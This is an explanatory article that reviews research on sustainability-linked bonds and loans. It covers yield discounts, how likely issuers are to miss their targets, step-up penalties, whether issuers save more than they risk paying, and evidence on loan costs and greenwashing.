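The 24 charity and offset bonds had an average yield discount of 1.9 basis points. Feldhütter and colleagues estimated how this discount varied with the issuer's characteristics and used this to predict the label discount on the 51 bonds that pay the penalty to investors. The predicted discount averaged 1.2 basis points, which saves the issuer of a $500 million bond $60,000 a year. The researchers compare these figures with an average discount of about 3.4 basis points on green bonds.

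The discount estimate of 1.2 basis points is less reliable than the estimate of 1.9. The largest issuers of charity and offset bonds were mostly Japanese companies, such as Ajinomoto and Shiseido, while the largest issuers of the other bonds included Enel, Novartis and General Mills. The charity and offset issuers were also smaller and had better credit ratings, and the issuer characteristics explained only about 18% of the variation in the discount. Almost a third of the daily predictions were negative. But the average stayed small and positive throughout the period, so a label discount of 1 to 2 basis points is a reasonable working figure.

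### How likely issuers are to miss

Feldhütter and colleagues used each company's past figures to estimate the chance that its indicator would be on the wrong side of the target at the deadline. They assumed that the indicator changes every year by a steady amount, the trend, plus a random amount, and they estimated the size of both from those figures.

There is often very little data for estimating the chance that a company will miss its target. General Mills emitted 0.88 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2018, 0.71 in 2019 and 0.75 in 2020, and its target for 2025 was 0.59. Emissions fell by 0.17 in the first year and rose by 0.04 in the second, an average fall of 0.065 a year. At that rate, they would drop to about 0.43 by 2025, well below the target. But the two changes are so different that a rough calculation still gives a 31% chance of a miss. To reduce this noise, Feldhütter and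 colleagues gave each company's own estimate a weight of only 25% and the average for all companies 75%.

They made the calculation under three assumptions about what the company does after it sells the bond.

| Assumption | All targets | Emissions targets | Other targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The past trend continues | 39% | 37% | 41% |
| The company improves twice as fast | 14% | 16% | 11% |
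| It improves twice as fast and its results vary half as much | 14% | 15% | 12% |

The 39% chance of missing the target is the most informative figure because it is estimated on the assumption that the bond has no effect on the company's conduct. A company that continued its past trend should miss a target beyond "business as usual" more than half the time. On these estimates it would meet the target 61% of the time, and Feldhütter and colleagues conclude that issuers choose easy targets.

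More recent results suggest that the share of issuers missing their targets could exceed 39%. Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition* reports that Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor missed emissions targets and owe investors penalties. GlobalCapital's *Sustainability-linked finance's next big test* reports that two issuers missed targets in a single week and that hundreds more bonds are due for review. In a draft paper on bonds issued between 2019 and 2025, Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq classed the issuer as off track in 58% of 531 yearly observations. An issuer can be off track one year and still meet its target later, so this is not a miss rate. But if 58% of issuers did miss, the expected penalty on the seven-year bond would be about 6.2 basis points instead of 1.5 to 4.2.

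### What investors pay in practice

For the bonds whose penalty goes to investors, Feldhütter and colleagues also compared actual prices with the limits. An ordinary bond with the same coupon and maturity would have cost $90.93 per $100 of principal on average, and the label discount would raise that to $90.99. The linked bonds traded at $91.51, 58 cents more than the ordinary bond. About 6 cents of that premium was for the label and 52 cents for the possible extra coupons.

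The extra coupons averaged about $1.04 per $100 if the issuer missed every target, so the average price was a little more than halfway from the floor to the ceiling. Feldhütter and colleagues found no evidence of mispricing.

However, the extra coupons seem to have been worth less than 52 cents. Feldhütter and colleagues' results imply an expected value of about 30 cents if companies continue their past trend and 11 cents if they improve twice as fast. The researchers suggest that investors pay more than the expected value because the bonds work as a kind of insurance, paying out when a company does badly on sustainability. The evidence for this is weak for emissions targets, the most common kind.

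A simpler explanation for the premium is that investors pay more for bonds they can easily resell, and recently issued bonds usually trade the most. The linked bonds were 1.1 years old on average, compared with 5.9 years for the ordinary bonds, and traded about 2.5 times a day, compared with 1.5. Once Feldhütter and colleagues controlled for age, number of trades and trading volume, the average premium fell from 58 cents to minus 1 cent.

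That estimate has a standard error of 15 cents, so the true premium could plausibly be as high as 28 cents. The fair premium is about 17 cents if companies improve twice as fast as before, which is within this range, but about 36 cents if they continue their past trend, which is above it. So after the controls, investors either expected most issuers to meet their targets or paid too little for the extra coupons. The controls may also remove too much, because linked bonds are a new product and nearly always younger than the ordinary bonds beside them, so the effect of the step-up is hard to separate from the effect of being new.

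### Whether a larger step-up buys a larger discount

Under Lefournier's rule, doubling the step-up should double the expected penalty. If investors ignored the size of the step-up, an issuer would have no financial reason to offer more than the minimum.

Feldhütter and colleagues found that investors pay more for bonds with larger penalties. Each additional dollar of maximum penalty was associated with a price $1.20 higher, or $1.07 higher after controlling for liquidity. An increase is expected, but this one is too large, since an extra dollar that investors have at most a 39% chance of receiving should add less than 40 cents. Perhaps bonds with large penalties also have harder targets. Feldhütter and colleagues also calculated an expected penalty for each bond by multiplying the penalty by the estimated chance that the issuer would miss its target. Each dollar of expected penalty should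 raise the price by about one dollar. Their estimates ranged from $1.05 to $1.92, but only half were statistically significant.

In a draft paper, Long and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that investors price the existence of a penalty but not its size. They compared the credit spreads of 551 sustainability-linked bonds in the first month of trading, adjusting for currency, sector and year of issue. Each additional basis point of step-up was associated with a spread 0.45 basis points higher, but this was not significantly different from zero (standard error 0.32). Having a step-up clause at all was associated with a spread 49 basis points lower.

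Neither result is strong. In theory, each basis point of step-up on the seven-year bond should lower the spread by 0.06 to 0.17 basis points. The margin of error in the draft covers almost that whole range, so the test could hardly have detected fair pricing. It compared bonds from different companies, whose spreads differ by hundreds of basis points for reasons unrelated to sustainability. The same problem undermines the 49-basis-point result, which is more than four times what the step-up on the seven-year bond would be worth if a miss were certain. More likely, companies that include a step-up clause are safer borrowers in ways that currency, sector and year do not capture.

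The other main result in *Beyond Green Claims*, by Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, concerns an index of how enforceable a bond's terms are. A bond scores higher for a penalty clause, outside verification and a duty to report. One draft associated an increase of one standard deviation in the index with a spread 70 to 75 basis points lower, but the estimate shrank to about 50 basis points in the draft with the step-up results.

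Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq (2026) are much more cautious in the later version, *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, published by an economics institute at Oxford. They compare 915 bonds with ordinary bonds from the same issuer or its parent company. The difference falls to between 3.7 and 10.0 basis points, is only marginally precise, and weakens when they match the bonds more strictly. They add that the evidence does not establish that stronger terms cause cheaper borrowing, and report that 92% of the bonds have all three kinds of provision, which leaves few others for comparison.

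None of the three findings in the abstract of the Oxford version is about the size of the step-up, so the claim that investors ignore size rests on the earlier draft. Feldhütter and colleagues' evidence is better because they compared bonds from the same company on the same day. Investors probably do pay for larger step-ups, but how much is uncertain, and at the usual sizes it can only be a few basis points.

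Investors also react little to news about a target. In the earlier draft, spreads moved no differently after an issuer reported being off track than after it reported being on track, and the Oxford version again finds limited and mixed reactions. A weak reaction is not very surprising, because even if the chance of a miss on the seven-year bond rose from 39% to 100%, the fair yield would fall by only about 6.5 basis points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly movements.

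### Why better terms cannot cut the cost of capital much

Lefournier argues that no choice of terms would make linked bonds much cheaper for issuers. In one of his examples, a ten-year bond's coupon rises by 25 basis points for the last four years if the issuer misses its target, and there is a 50% chance that it will. The fair discount is 5 basis points, or €50,000 a year on €100 million. If a company got the same reduction on all its debt, and raised 80% of its funding from debt at 4% and the rest from shareholders who require 12%, its total cost of capital would fall only from 5.60% to 5.56%.

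The rule has three terms that an issuer could try to increase.

- *The share of the bond's life.* An ambitious target takes several years to reach and most bonds mature within ten, so in practice the higher coupon can apply for about 10% to 40% of the bond's life. Issuers also tend to pair larger step-ups with later target dates, according to research by Ul Haq and Doumbia that Lefournier cites. Doubling the step-up and halving the period leaves the discount where it was.
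- *The chance of a miss.* A harder target earns a larger discount, but the issuer is then more likely to pay it back through the penalty, and to be embarrassed as well.
- *The step-up.* This has no natural limit. Raising it to 2 percentage points in the same example gives a discount of 40 basis points, which is substantial.

Lefournier argues that neither issuers nor investors would want large step-ups. The issuer would pay 40 basis points less than on an ordinary bond if it met the target and 40 more if it missed. Investors would take the other side of this bet against a company that knows its own plans and can influence the result. They would suspect that the company was more likely to meet the target than it appeared, so they would offer a smaller discount.

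GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* is more hopeful, arguing that if issuers offered substantial step-ups and demanding targets, investors would value them and accept lower spreads. An issuer that then met its target would keep the benefit. Lefournier's point about risk does not rule this out. He notes that the yield on French ten-year government bonds had recently risen by 3 percentage points in two and a half years, and investors who can tolerate that could presumably tolerate 40 basis points.

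His point about the company's influence over the result is harder to answer. If a step-up were so large that the company would certainly do whatever was needed to meet its target, investors who understood this would expect no extra coupons and would pay nothing for them. More generally, the more effective the penalty is, the less investors pay for the chance of receiving it. The issuer could still get a discount from investors who valued the improvement itself, but the label discount that Feldhütter and colleagues measured is only 1 to 2 basis points.

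## Whether bond issuers save more than they risk paying

If a linked bond is fairly priced, its step-up costs the issuer nothing on average. But Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, found that many issuers saved more interest by selling a linked bond than they would pay in penalties even if they missed every target. They called this a "free lunch".

Even when a company saves more from the lower yield than the penalty would take back, it still has a financial reason to meet the target after selling the bond, because it keeps the lower yield either way and avoids the penalty if it succeeds. The problem arises when the company decides whether to sell the bond, since it could profit from the sale even if it has no intention of trying to meet the target.

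### The break-even discount

The lower yield saves the issuer interest over the whole life of the bond:

saving = principal × yield discount × maturity

The issuer has a free lunch if this saving is larger than the maximum penalty. Dividing both amounts by the principal and the maturity gives a simpler test:

yield discount > time-weighted step-up

The seven-year bond in the previous section, whose step-up of 25 basis points can apply in the last three years, has a break-even discount of 10.7 basis points. If the company raised $500 million at a discount of 20 basis points, it would save $7 million and risk $3.75 million, so it would gain $3.25 million even if it missed its target. At a discount of 5 basis points, it would save only $1.75 million, and missing the target would leave it $2 million worse off than with an ordinary bond.

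Asking whether an issuer saves more than it risks paying is nearly the same as asking whether investors paid more than the ceiling price. A fair discount on the seven-year bond is only about 2.5 to 6 basis points, so the issuer's savings can exceed the possible penalty only if investors overpaid by a wide margin.

### How the estimated discount changed

Kölbel and Lambillon paired each linked bond with an ordinary bond from the same issuer, in the same currency and with the same priority in bankruptcy. Either both bonds were callable or neither was. From the ordinary bonds that qualified, they chose the one closest in issue date, maturity and size, then compared the two bonds' yields at issue.

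Their January 2022 draft had 102 pairs of bonds, with linked bonds issued up to the end of 2021. The linked bonds yielded an average of 29.2 basis points less than the bonds they were paired with, and the average step-up was 26.6 basis points. On those figures, the average issuer would have gained even if it had paid the higher coupon from the first day.

In a December 2022 draft, Kölbel and Lambillon extended the sample to June 2022. With 145 pairs of bonds, the discount fell to 9.1 basis points and was no longer statistically significant. Its standard error was about 7 basis points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a discount of 23 basis points to a yield 5 basis points higher than on ordinary bonds. When they adjusted for changes in government yields and credit spreads between each pair's issue dates, the discount rose to about 21.5 basis points and became significant.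 Further adjustments, including for differences in size and legal protections, left it between 19 and 22 basis points.

The results by year explain most of the fall. The 91 linked bonds issued in 2021 had an average discount of 34 basis points before the adjustments and 37 after them. The 44 issued in the first half of 2022 yielded 42 basis points more than their ordinary counterparts before the adjustments, and about the same after them. The overall average of 9.1 basis points is therefore not typical of either period. Kölbel and Lambillon thought the invasion of Ukraine and the turmoil in bond markets had probably contributed to the change.

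They also found that the discount was about 30 basis points larger on an issuer's first linked bond than on its later ones. They attribute this to investors treating the first bond as a sign of commitment and learning little from the next. If so, a company could get most of the gain only once. But the estimate has a standard error of about 16 basis points, so the true difference could be close to zero or as large as 60.

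Kölbel and Lambillon released the paper through the Swiss Finance Institute in January 2023, and other researchers still cited it as a working paper in late 2024.

### Where the average gain of $3 million comes from

In the December draft, the average issuer saved $7.1 million and risked a maximum penalty of $4.1 million, so it would still gain $3.0 million if it missed every target. The saving exceeded the maximum penalty for 64 of the 145 bonds.

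The January draft had similar totals, with $7.6 million saved, $4.1 million at risk and a free lunch on 55 of 102 bonds. However, Kölbel and Lambillon counted the saving in that draft only up to the target date, an average of 4.2 years, although an issuer benefits from the lower initial yield until the bond matures. Counting all seven years would have raised the January saving to roughly $12.7 million, so by the same measure the saving fell by more than 40% between the drafts.

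The December figures seem inconsistent with the sample averages. The average linked bond raised $408 million for 7.1 years at a discount of 9.1 basis points, and its step-up of 25.7 basis points could apply for 3.0 years. A bond with exactly these features would have saved its issuer less than the penalty for missing the target.

| Calculation | Saving | Maximum penalty | Gain after missing every target |
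| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kölbel and Lambillon's average over 145 bonds | $7.1 million | $4.1 million | $3.0 million |
| One bond with average features, discount of 9.1 bp | $2.6 million | $3.1 million | –$0.5 million |
| The same bond, discount of 21.6 bp | $6.3 million | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |

The first two rows differ because multiplying averages together generally doesn't give the average of the products. Suppose there are only two bonds, both lasting seven years. A $700 million bond has a discount of 20 basis points, and a $100 million bond yields 2 basis points more than an ordinary one. The average size is $400 million and the average discount is 9 basis points, which together imply a saving of $2.5 million. But the large bond saves $9.8 million and the small one loses $140,000, so the average saving is $4.8 million. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure here because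 it doesn't account for the larger bond having the larger discount.

Something similar must have happened in Kölbel and Lambillon's sample. If every bond had had a discount of 9.1 basis points, the average saving could not have exceeded about $4 million, even if the largest bonds were also the longest. For the average to reach $7.1 million, the larger or longer bonds must have had bigger discounts than the rest.

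Both calculations are valid, but they measure different things. The $7.1 million figure is for issuers as a group, and a few large borrowers can dominate it. The $2.6 million figure is for a bond of average size with the average discount. In the January draft, the 47 callable bonds saved an average of $14.7 million each and the other 55 only $1.6 million, so callable bonds accounted for almost 90% of the total. The averages also hid large losses. The 55 issuers with a free lunch would have gained an average of $14.5 million each after missing every target, so the other 47 would have lost about $9.4 million each.

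The count of 64 bonds that appear to save more than their maximum penalty is weaker evidence than it seems, because the yield gaps varied so much from pair to pair. Kölbel and Lambillon's test results imply a standard deviation of about 84 basis points, nearly eight times the break-even discount of 10.9 for their average bond. If linked bonds had no discount on average and the gaps were normally distributed around zero with that standard deviation, about 45% of the bonds, or 65 out of 145, would still appear to save more than the maximum penalty. The actual count is therefore about what chance alone would produce.

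### What the yield gap includes besides the label

Much of this variation probably comes from timing. The ordinary bonds were on average 1.4 years older than the linked bonds, a gap that Kölbel and Lambillon call the "Achilles heel" of their method. The linked bonds were issued on average in September 2021, and the ordinary ones in March 2020, when the pandemic was unsettling credit markets. A company that borrowed at a high spread in 2020 and a lower one in 2021 would seem to have earned a discount for the label, even if its spread had fallen for other reasons.

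The adjustments for government yields and credit spreads deal with part of this problem, but they use market-wide figures and miss most changes in a single company's prospects. In the January draft, the issuer's credit rating had changed between the two dates in 36 of the 102 pairs. Excluding those pairs gave similar results, although a company can become safer or riskier without a rating change.

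The yield gap also includes what investors pay for possible step-ups. This does not refute the free-lunch claim, because the calculation behind it already subtracts the whole penalty as if a miss were certain. The payment for step-ups matters more for issuers whose discount falls below the break-even level. With a 39% chance of a miss, the expected penalty on Kölbel and Lambillon's average bond is about 4.2 basis points. A discount of 9.1 basis points would leave the issuer 4.9 basis points better off on average, or about $1.4 million over the bond's life, but the issuer would still lose about $500,000 if it missed its target.

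### Bonds sold above the ceiling price

Berrada and colleagues calculated the floor and ceiling prices from market yields on the issue date, using yield curves for bonds with the same credit rating, currency and industry, so they didn't need an older bond from the same issuer. Their sample had 336 linked bonds issued between December 2018 and February 2022, but they could calculate the mispricing measure for only 146. Issuers sold 36% of these, about 53 bonds, above the ceiling, which means they saved more than they risked paying in penalties.

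Issuers sold an even larger share of them, 53%, below the floor. The average bond was also priced below it, so the results do not show that linked bonds were overpriced in general.

Only about 11% of the bonds were priced between the limits, where every fairly priced bond without a label discount should be. This suggests a lot of measurement error. A yield curve for a whole industry and rating cannot be exact for each company. On the seven-year bond, an error of about 10 basis points would move the price from the floor to the ceiling. A company slightly safer than its peers would therefore seem to have sold an overpriced bond.

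Berrada and colleagues tested whether the mispricing was real by tracking the bonds' prices after issue. If investors had overpaid, prices should have fallen once trading began, and they did fall relative to those of other sustainability-linked bonds. A one-standard-deviation increase in the mispricing measure, about 8 units, was associated with a return 0.56 percentage points lower over the next 20 trading days.

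This supports the idea that some bonds were too expensive, but the fall was small compared with the measured mispricing. One unit is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, which is 59 cents per $100 on the seven-year bond. Eight units would be almost $5, so a fall of 56 cents would correct only about an eighth of the mispricing. The test may also overstate the effect because it uses the issue price to calculate both the mispricing and the later return. If a database records that price too high, the bond will look overpriced and its later return will look poor.

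Overpricing should also benefit shareholders, since it lets their company borrow more cheaply. Berrada and colleagues examined the share prices of the issuers of 99 linked bonds and found larger gains when the bond was both more overpriced and larger relative to the company's market value. An increase of one standard deviation in both was associated with a share return 0.92 percentage points higher in the five trading days after the issue. They found no such pattern in the five days before the issue or between the fifth and tenth days after it.

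A transfer from bondholders probably explains only part of the effect. On the seven-year bond in this comparison, mispricing of that size would be worth about $4.25 per $100. The bond is worth about 8% as much as the company's shares, so the overpayment would come to 0.34% of the shares' value, little more than a third of the estimated effect. Perhaps good news about the company raised the price of both its bonds and its shares.

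### Estimates for later years

Kocyigit, Schiereck and Hachenberg, in *The Sustainium Effect and Step-up Penalties of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, repeated the matching for 90 linked bonds issued between 2021 and September 2023. They required both bonds in a pair to have the same credit rating, or no rating, but the ordinary bonds were again about 1.4 years older. They report a yield discount of 13 to 30 basis points.

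In the simplest comparison of their data, the linked bonds yielded only 7.8 basis points less than the ordinary ones, relative to government bonds, and the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate of 13 basis points comes from a regression in which a company's yield rises by 1.15 percentage points for every point that government yields rise. Government yields were about 38 basis points higher when companies issued the linked bonds, so the regression subtracts 43 basis points from the linked bonds' yields instead of 38, which accounts for the whole difference between 7.8 and 13. The estimate of 30 uses only the 40 pairs with both a credit rating and an ESG score.

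The average step-up in this sample was 26.3 basis points and could apply for about 2.4 years out of 7.4, which gives a break-even discount of 8.4 basis points. The average issuer therefore saved more than it risked paying according to the regression estimates of the discount, which are above that level, but not according to the simple estimate, which is just below it.

The results by year resemble Kölbel and Lambillon's. The table gives the difference between the yields of linked and ordinary bonds in each year.

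| Year of issue | Kölbel and Lambillon, before adjustments | Kölbel and Lambillon, adjusted for government yields and credit spreads | Kocyigit and colleagues, relative to government bonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 34 bp lower | 37 bp lower | 42 bp lower |
| 2022 | 42 bp higher | 1 bp higher | 6 bp higher |
| 2023 | not covered | not covered | 24 bp higher |

The label may not have caused the extra 24 basis points in 2023. Kocyigit and colleagues adjusted for government yields but not for the general level of credit spreads. If investors demanded higher spreads from all companies in 2023 than in the preceding years, any new bond would look more expensive than an older one. The same omission could exaggerate the discount they found for 2021, although Kölbel and Lambillon adjusted for market-wide spreads and still found a large discount that year. Kölbel and Lambillon's figures for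 2022 cover only the first half of the year.

The main exception is *Financial Incentives for US Corporate Green Bonds* (Kim, 2025), which studied 103 dollar-denominated linked bonds issued between 2019 and June 2024. It found that they yielded about 50 basis points less than similar ordinary bonds, and still about 47 less in 2023. Banks also charged lower fees for selling them, by about 1.5% of the amount raised. A reduction of that size would alone have covered the maximum penalty of 1.4% on the General Mills bond.

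There are reasons to doubt these figures. The 50 basis point difference for linked bonds is in plain yields, so differences in issue dates could account for some of it. Kim used the same matching method for green bonds and found a plain yield discount of 21 basis points, which shrank to an insignificant 4 when measured relative to government yields. Fees on linked and ordinary bonds did not differ significantly before matching.

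Kim also contradicts Kölbel and Lambillon's finding that first-time issuers receive a larger discount. In Kim's sample, companies that had issued several linked bonds received a discount of about 75 basis points, compared with 41 for first-time issuers. Kim suggests that repeat issuers have earned investors' trust by meeting their targets. Few could have done so by June 2024, because most linked bonds date from 2021 or later and the step-up date in Berrada and colleagues' sample came on average 4.6 years after issue. Because the two studies conflict, it is unclear whether a first bond earns a larger or smaller discount than later ones.

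Public-sector borrowers now expect to save little by labelling a bond sustainable. *ESG bond market is stuck in equilibrium* (2026), a survey by the think tank OMFIF, found that only half of the issuers believed investors accept lower yields on sustainable bonds. Some of that half put the benefit below 3 basis points, and others below 1. Nearly all the issuers that still sold sustainable bonds chose ones that fund specified projects over sustainability-linked ones.

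Companies in Europe, long the largest market, have nearly stopped issuing linked bonds. According to the *ESG Finance Report* (2026) from AFME, a trade body for European financial markets, issuance in the first quarter of 2026 was €0.52 billion, almost 90% less than a year earlier. Companies would be unlikely to give up a saving of 47 basis points, nearly $2 million a year on a $400 million bond, even if they had other reasons to avoid linked bonds, such as fear of publicly missing a target.

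### Which issuers could have had a free lunch

Companies that issued linked bonds in 2021 are the most likely to have saved more than they risked paying, because that is the only year in which Kölbel and Lambillon, as well as Kocyigit and colleagues, found a large discount. But the discount was probably much smaller than the 34 to 42 basis points they measured. Feldhütter and colleagues found that linked bonds later traded close to their fair value. If issuers had sold them at a discount of 34 basis points when a fair discount was at most 6, the price of a seven-year bond would have had to fall by about $1.70 per $100 to reach fair value.

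Berrada and colleagues, whose sample consists largely of bonds from 2021, think that trading largely corrected the mispricing within 20 days. The average return over those days was only –0.07%. After allowing for accrued interest, prices fell by about 30 cents, which corresponds to overpricing of roughly 5 basis points. Adding this to a fair discount of 2.5 to 6 basis points suggests a total of about 8 to 11 when the bonds were issued, close to the break-even level for an ordinary linked bond. The calculation is rough because general movements in interest rates also affected these returns, but it suggests that the average issuer in 2021 roughly broke even after a complete miss, while those with better prices or smaller penalties came out ahead.

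Large European companies with callable bonds had the biggest measured savings. However, Kölbel and Lambillon pointed out in January 2022 that the European Central Bank was buying corporate bonds at the time. Its purchases made bonds from highly rated European companies scarce, so these companies might have borrowed cheaply without the sustainability-linked label. Berrada and colleagues found that companies with better ESG ratings tended to sell their linked bonds at higher prices relative to the limits, but Kölbel and Lambillon found no clear effect of an issuer's ESG record.

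Companies with small penalties needed a much smaller discount. In the January 2022 sample, just over half of the bonds had a maximum penalty below $2 million. These penalties averaged 0.3% of the principal, or about 4 basis points a year over seven years, so even a modest discount would have covered them.

From 2022 onwards, there is only weak evidence that issuers save more than they risk paying on a bond with the usual step-up. If the chance of a miss is 39% and the label discount is 2 basis points, the issuer of a fairly priced bond comes out ahead after a miss only when the time-weighted step-up is below about 3.3 basis points. A 25 basis point step-up would meet that condition if it applied only in the last year of an eight-year bond. The issuer's gain could then never exceed the label discount, which is $100,000 a year on $500 million, before the cost of outside opinions and verification.

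An issuer that knows it will meet its target can do better, because it keeps the whole discount and pays no penalty. Kölbel and Lambillon mention the supermarket chain Tesco, which critics accused of issuing a linked bond whose target it had already nearly met. If investors assumed that such a company was as likely to miss as any other, they would accept a yield 2.5 to 6 basis points lower. On a $500 million bond, the company would save $125,000 to $300,000 a year without changing anything.

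## Reputation, investor access and what loan borrowers pay

Saving a few hundred thousand dollars a year is a weak reason for a large company to take on targets, auditors and reports. Borrowers don't seem to save even that much on sustainability-linked loans, which start with about the same margin as ordinary loans and carry higher fees. Companies have still signed hundreds of billions of dollars of these loans, so either the borrowers gain something besides cheaper money or their banks benefit.

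### What a linked loan costs the borrower

*Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2023) studied 1,606 linked loans signed between 2017 and 2021. It compared the spreads the same bank charged the same company in the same year on linked and ordinary loans, which removes most of the effect of borrower risk. The linked loans had lower spreads, but the difference was not statistically significant.

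A linked loan could still become cheaper once the borrower meets its targets. Du and colleagues found the terms of the adjustment for 121 loans. The largest possible discount averaged 4.87 basis points, while the average spread on linked loans was 154 basis points. On the average loan of $625 million, that discount would save about $0.3 million a year. Over the average maturity of 55 months, it would save about $1.4 million if the borrower met every target from the start and kept the loan fully drawn. Du and colleagues say the average borrower could save at most $0.3 million over the life of its loan, but that figure is one year's saving.

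Some discounts are much smaller. The asset manager BlackRock has a $4.4 billion credit line with targets that include the share of women among its senior leaders. If it meets at least two targets and stays above a minimum level on all of them, its fee falls by one basis point, or $440,000 a year on the whole line.

Spreads also leave out the fees that banks charge for arranging a loan and keeping it available. The April 2025 version of the paper by Kim and colleagues adds these fees to the spread. It covers 1,831 linked loans worth $989 billion, signed between 2016 and 2021. For 1,150 "high-transparency" loans, the public could find out which indicator affected the interest rate. These are called transparent loans below, and the other 681 (37%) are called opaque.

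Both groups had about the same spreads as ordinary loans but higher total costs. Compared with ordinary loans matched by country, industry, year and size, transparent loans cost 8.2 basis points more and opaque loans cost 16.2 more. In a larger comparison without matching, the differences were 12.6 and 17.6. The paper's headline figure of "up to 18 basis points" comes from the unmatched comparison, although its introduction attributes the figure to matched loans.

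An extra 8.2 to 16.2 basis points on a $500 million credit line is roughly $410,000 to $810,000 a year. The usual ratchet of 2.5 to 10 basis points could seldom offset that amount. A discount of 5 basis points saves $250,000 a year if the borrower has drawn the whole line, but only $42,500 if it has drawn 17%, the average for transparent borrowers before they took out a linked loan.

The estimates are uncertain. Only about a fifth of the loans had fee data, and the matched estimate for opaque loans could plausibly be anything from zero to more than 30 basis points. Linked loans also had more lead banks, an average of 5.2 against 3.9 for similar ordinary loans, and a larger group of banks may charge more for reasons unrelated to the label. Kim and colleagues suggest that the fees pay for extra administration and monitoring. There is less sign that anyone monitors opaque loans closely, so if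 that explanation is right, they should probably not cost more than transparent ones, but the data cannot establish whether they do.

### Whether the banks gain

If borrowers pay more and save little, banks may be the ones promoting these loans. Du and colleagues found that deposits grew faster at banks after the banks made linked loans. In the largest estimate, customer deposits grew 19.6 percentage points faster than at comparable banks. They conclude that depositors who care about sustainability prefer such banks and that lenders receive most of the benefit.

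That effect is very large for a product that few depositors can have heard of. Even in 2021, linked loans made up only 9.45% of the average lender's new corporate lending. Du and colleagues also found that banks whose deposits had been growing slowly were more likely to start making linked loans. Unusually slow growth in one year tends to recover the next, so these banks' deposit growth would probably have partly recovered anyway. Their lending grew more slowly than other banks' lending in the first year, but the difference disappeared by the second.

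Banks have more obvious reasons to offer linked loans. They earn the higher fees, and many have promised a set amount of sustainable finance. A linked loan can count towards that amount whatever the size of its ratchet. Du and colleagues found that the lenders tended to be large banks with long-standing ties to the borrower.

But Kim and colleagues doubt that banks are pushing the loans on reluctant customers, because the borrowers are mostly large, well-known companies that could borrow elsewhere and would be unlikely to pay extra for a label they didn't want. Among borrowers with data, 90% were in the top tenth of companies in their home country by market value.

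### What borrowers may be buying

Kim and colleagues consider three reasons why a borrower might want a linked loan:

- *Incentive.* The borrower wants a contract that rewards it for improving, so its performance should get better after it signs.
- *Certification.* The borrower already performs well and wants a bank to vouch for it. Its performance should stay good, and it should be willing to publish the terms.
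- *Greenwashing.* The borrower wants the label in place of real effort. It should hide the terms, and its performance may decline.

They tested these explanations by following 451 listed borrowers until 2022, mainly using ESG scores from the data company LSEG. Linked borrowers began with scores about 9 points higher than those of other companies, after adjusting for size and other characteristics. Except for the share price reaction, the table compares each group of loans or borrowers with similar ordinary loans or companies.

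| | Transparent loans | Opaque loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 8.2 bp higher | 16.2 bp higher |
| Share of credit lines drawn before the loan | 17% (similar companies: 22%) | 9% (similar companies: 23%) |
| Change in ESG score after the loan | up 1.6 points | down 1.8 points |
| Change in direct emissions per dollar of revenue | up 13% (not significant) | up 29% |
| Share price reaction, from the day before the announcement to three days after | up 0.48% | down 0.55% |

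The improvement among transparent borrowers disappeared in other tests, so Kim and colleagues reject the incentive explanation. They conclude that transparent borrowers use linked loans as certification and that opaque borrowers use them for greenwashing.

Du and colleagues also found no improvement on three ratings when they compared 293 linked borrowers with 1,861 similar companies. In another test, they matched the indicators in loan contracts to news reports of corporate misconduct and environmental damage, and found that these reports became more common after borrowers signed. That test had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the loans caused the increase.

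The evidence that these borrowers greenwash is weaker than the evidence that they fail to improve. In Kim and colleagues' matched sample, the opaque borrowers' average lead in ESG score over similar companies had already shrunk from 4.0 points three years before the loan to 0.8 points in the year before it. The paper's yearly estimates show no clear difference in prior trends, but part of the later decline may still have begun before the loan. Du and colleagues describe an earlier version of the paper as finding no deterioration. The rise in emissions is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how an agency scores a company.

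Low use of the credit lines is consistent with greenwashing but doesn't prove it. Opaque borrowers drew little both before and after signing, so the margin ratchet could never have much effect on what they paid. A company with a reserve credit line could therefore get the sustainability label at almost no risk, whatever its intentions.

Kim and colleagues found that transparent borrowers were less likely to renegotiate their loans after their ESG scores improved. They suggest that these companies were content with the discounts they had earned. The result also means that companies with worse scores were more likely to renegotiate, and they might have softened their targets when they did. The data do not record which terms changed.

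#### How much the market reaction is worth

The share price reaction is the best evidence that the label has value beyond the interest rate. A 0.48% rise adds $48 million to the value of a $10 billion company, nearly 200 times the yearly saving from a 5-basis-point discount on a fully drawn $500 million loan.

This probably overstates what the label itself is worth, because share prices often rise when a company announces any bank loan. When Kim and colleagues compared transparent loans with similar ordinary loans, the share-price reaction was between 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points better for the transparent loans, depending on how many days they counted. The clearer finding is that share prices reacted better to transparent loans than to opaque ones, though companies that publish their terms may also differ in other ways that investors like.

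Even the transparent loans often lacked published details that an investor would need to judge them. Only 34% had a published target, 22% had a published reward size and 15% had a published penalty size. Across all 1,831 loans, about one in five had a published target and fewer than one in ten had a published penalty.

The German engineering company Dürr was unusually open in 2019 when it announced that the interest rate on a €750 million loan would depend on its score from the rating agency EcoVadis, which was then 55. The rate would fall by 2 basis points if the score was 62 or more, and rise by 2 if it was 40 or less. Readers could see that the score could fall by 14 points without raising the rate. The Swiss telecoms company Swisscom, by contrast, reported that the margin on a CHF 1 billion credit line depended on its sustainability targets, but didn't disclose the indicators or the size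 of the adjustment.

### When a promise tells investors something

Any company can promise to cut its emissions. Economists call such a promise a signal if it helps investors tell committed companies from uncommitted ones. A promise can do this only if it costs more for companies that won't keep it, and the difference is large enough to deter them from making it.

A step-up does cost uncommitted companies more, because they are more likely to miss their targets. Suppose that linking a bond brings any issuer the same benefit, including a lower yield and a better reputation, after the cost of using the label. The bond separates the two kinds of company if:

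committed company's chance of a miss × maximum penalty < benefit < uncommitted company's chance of a miss × maximum penalty

If the benefit is below this range, nobody sells linked bonds. If it is above, everybody does, and the label reveals nothing about commitment.

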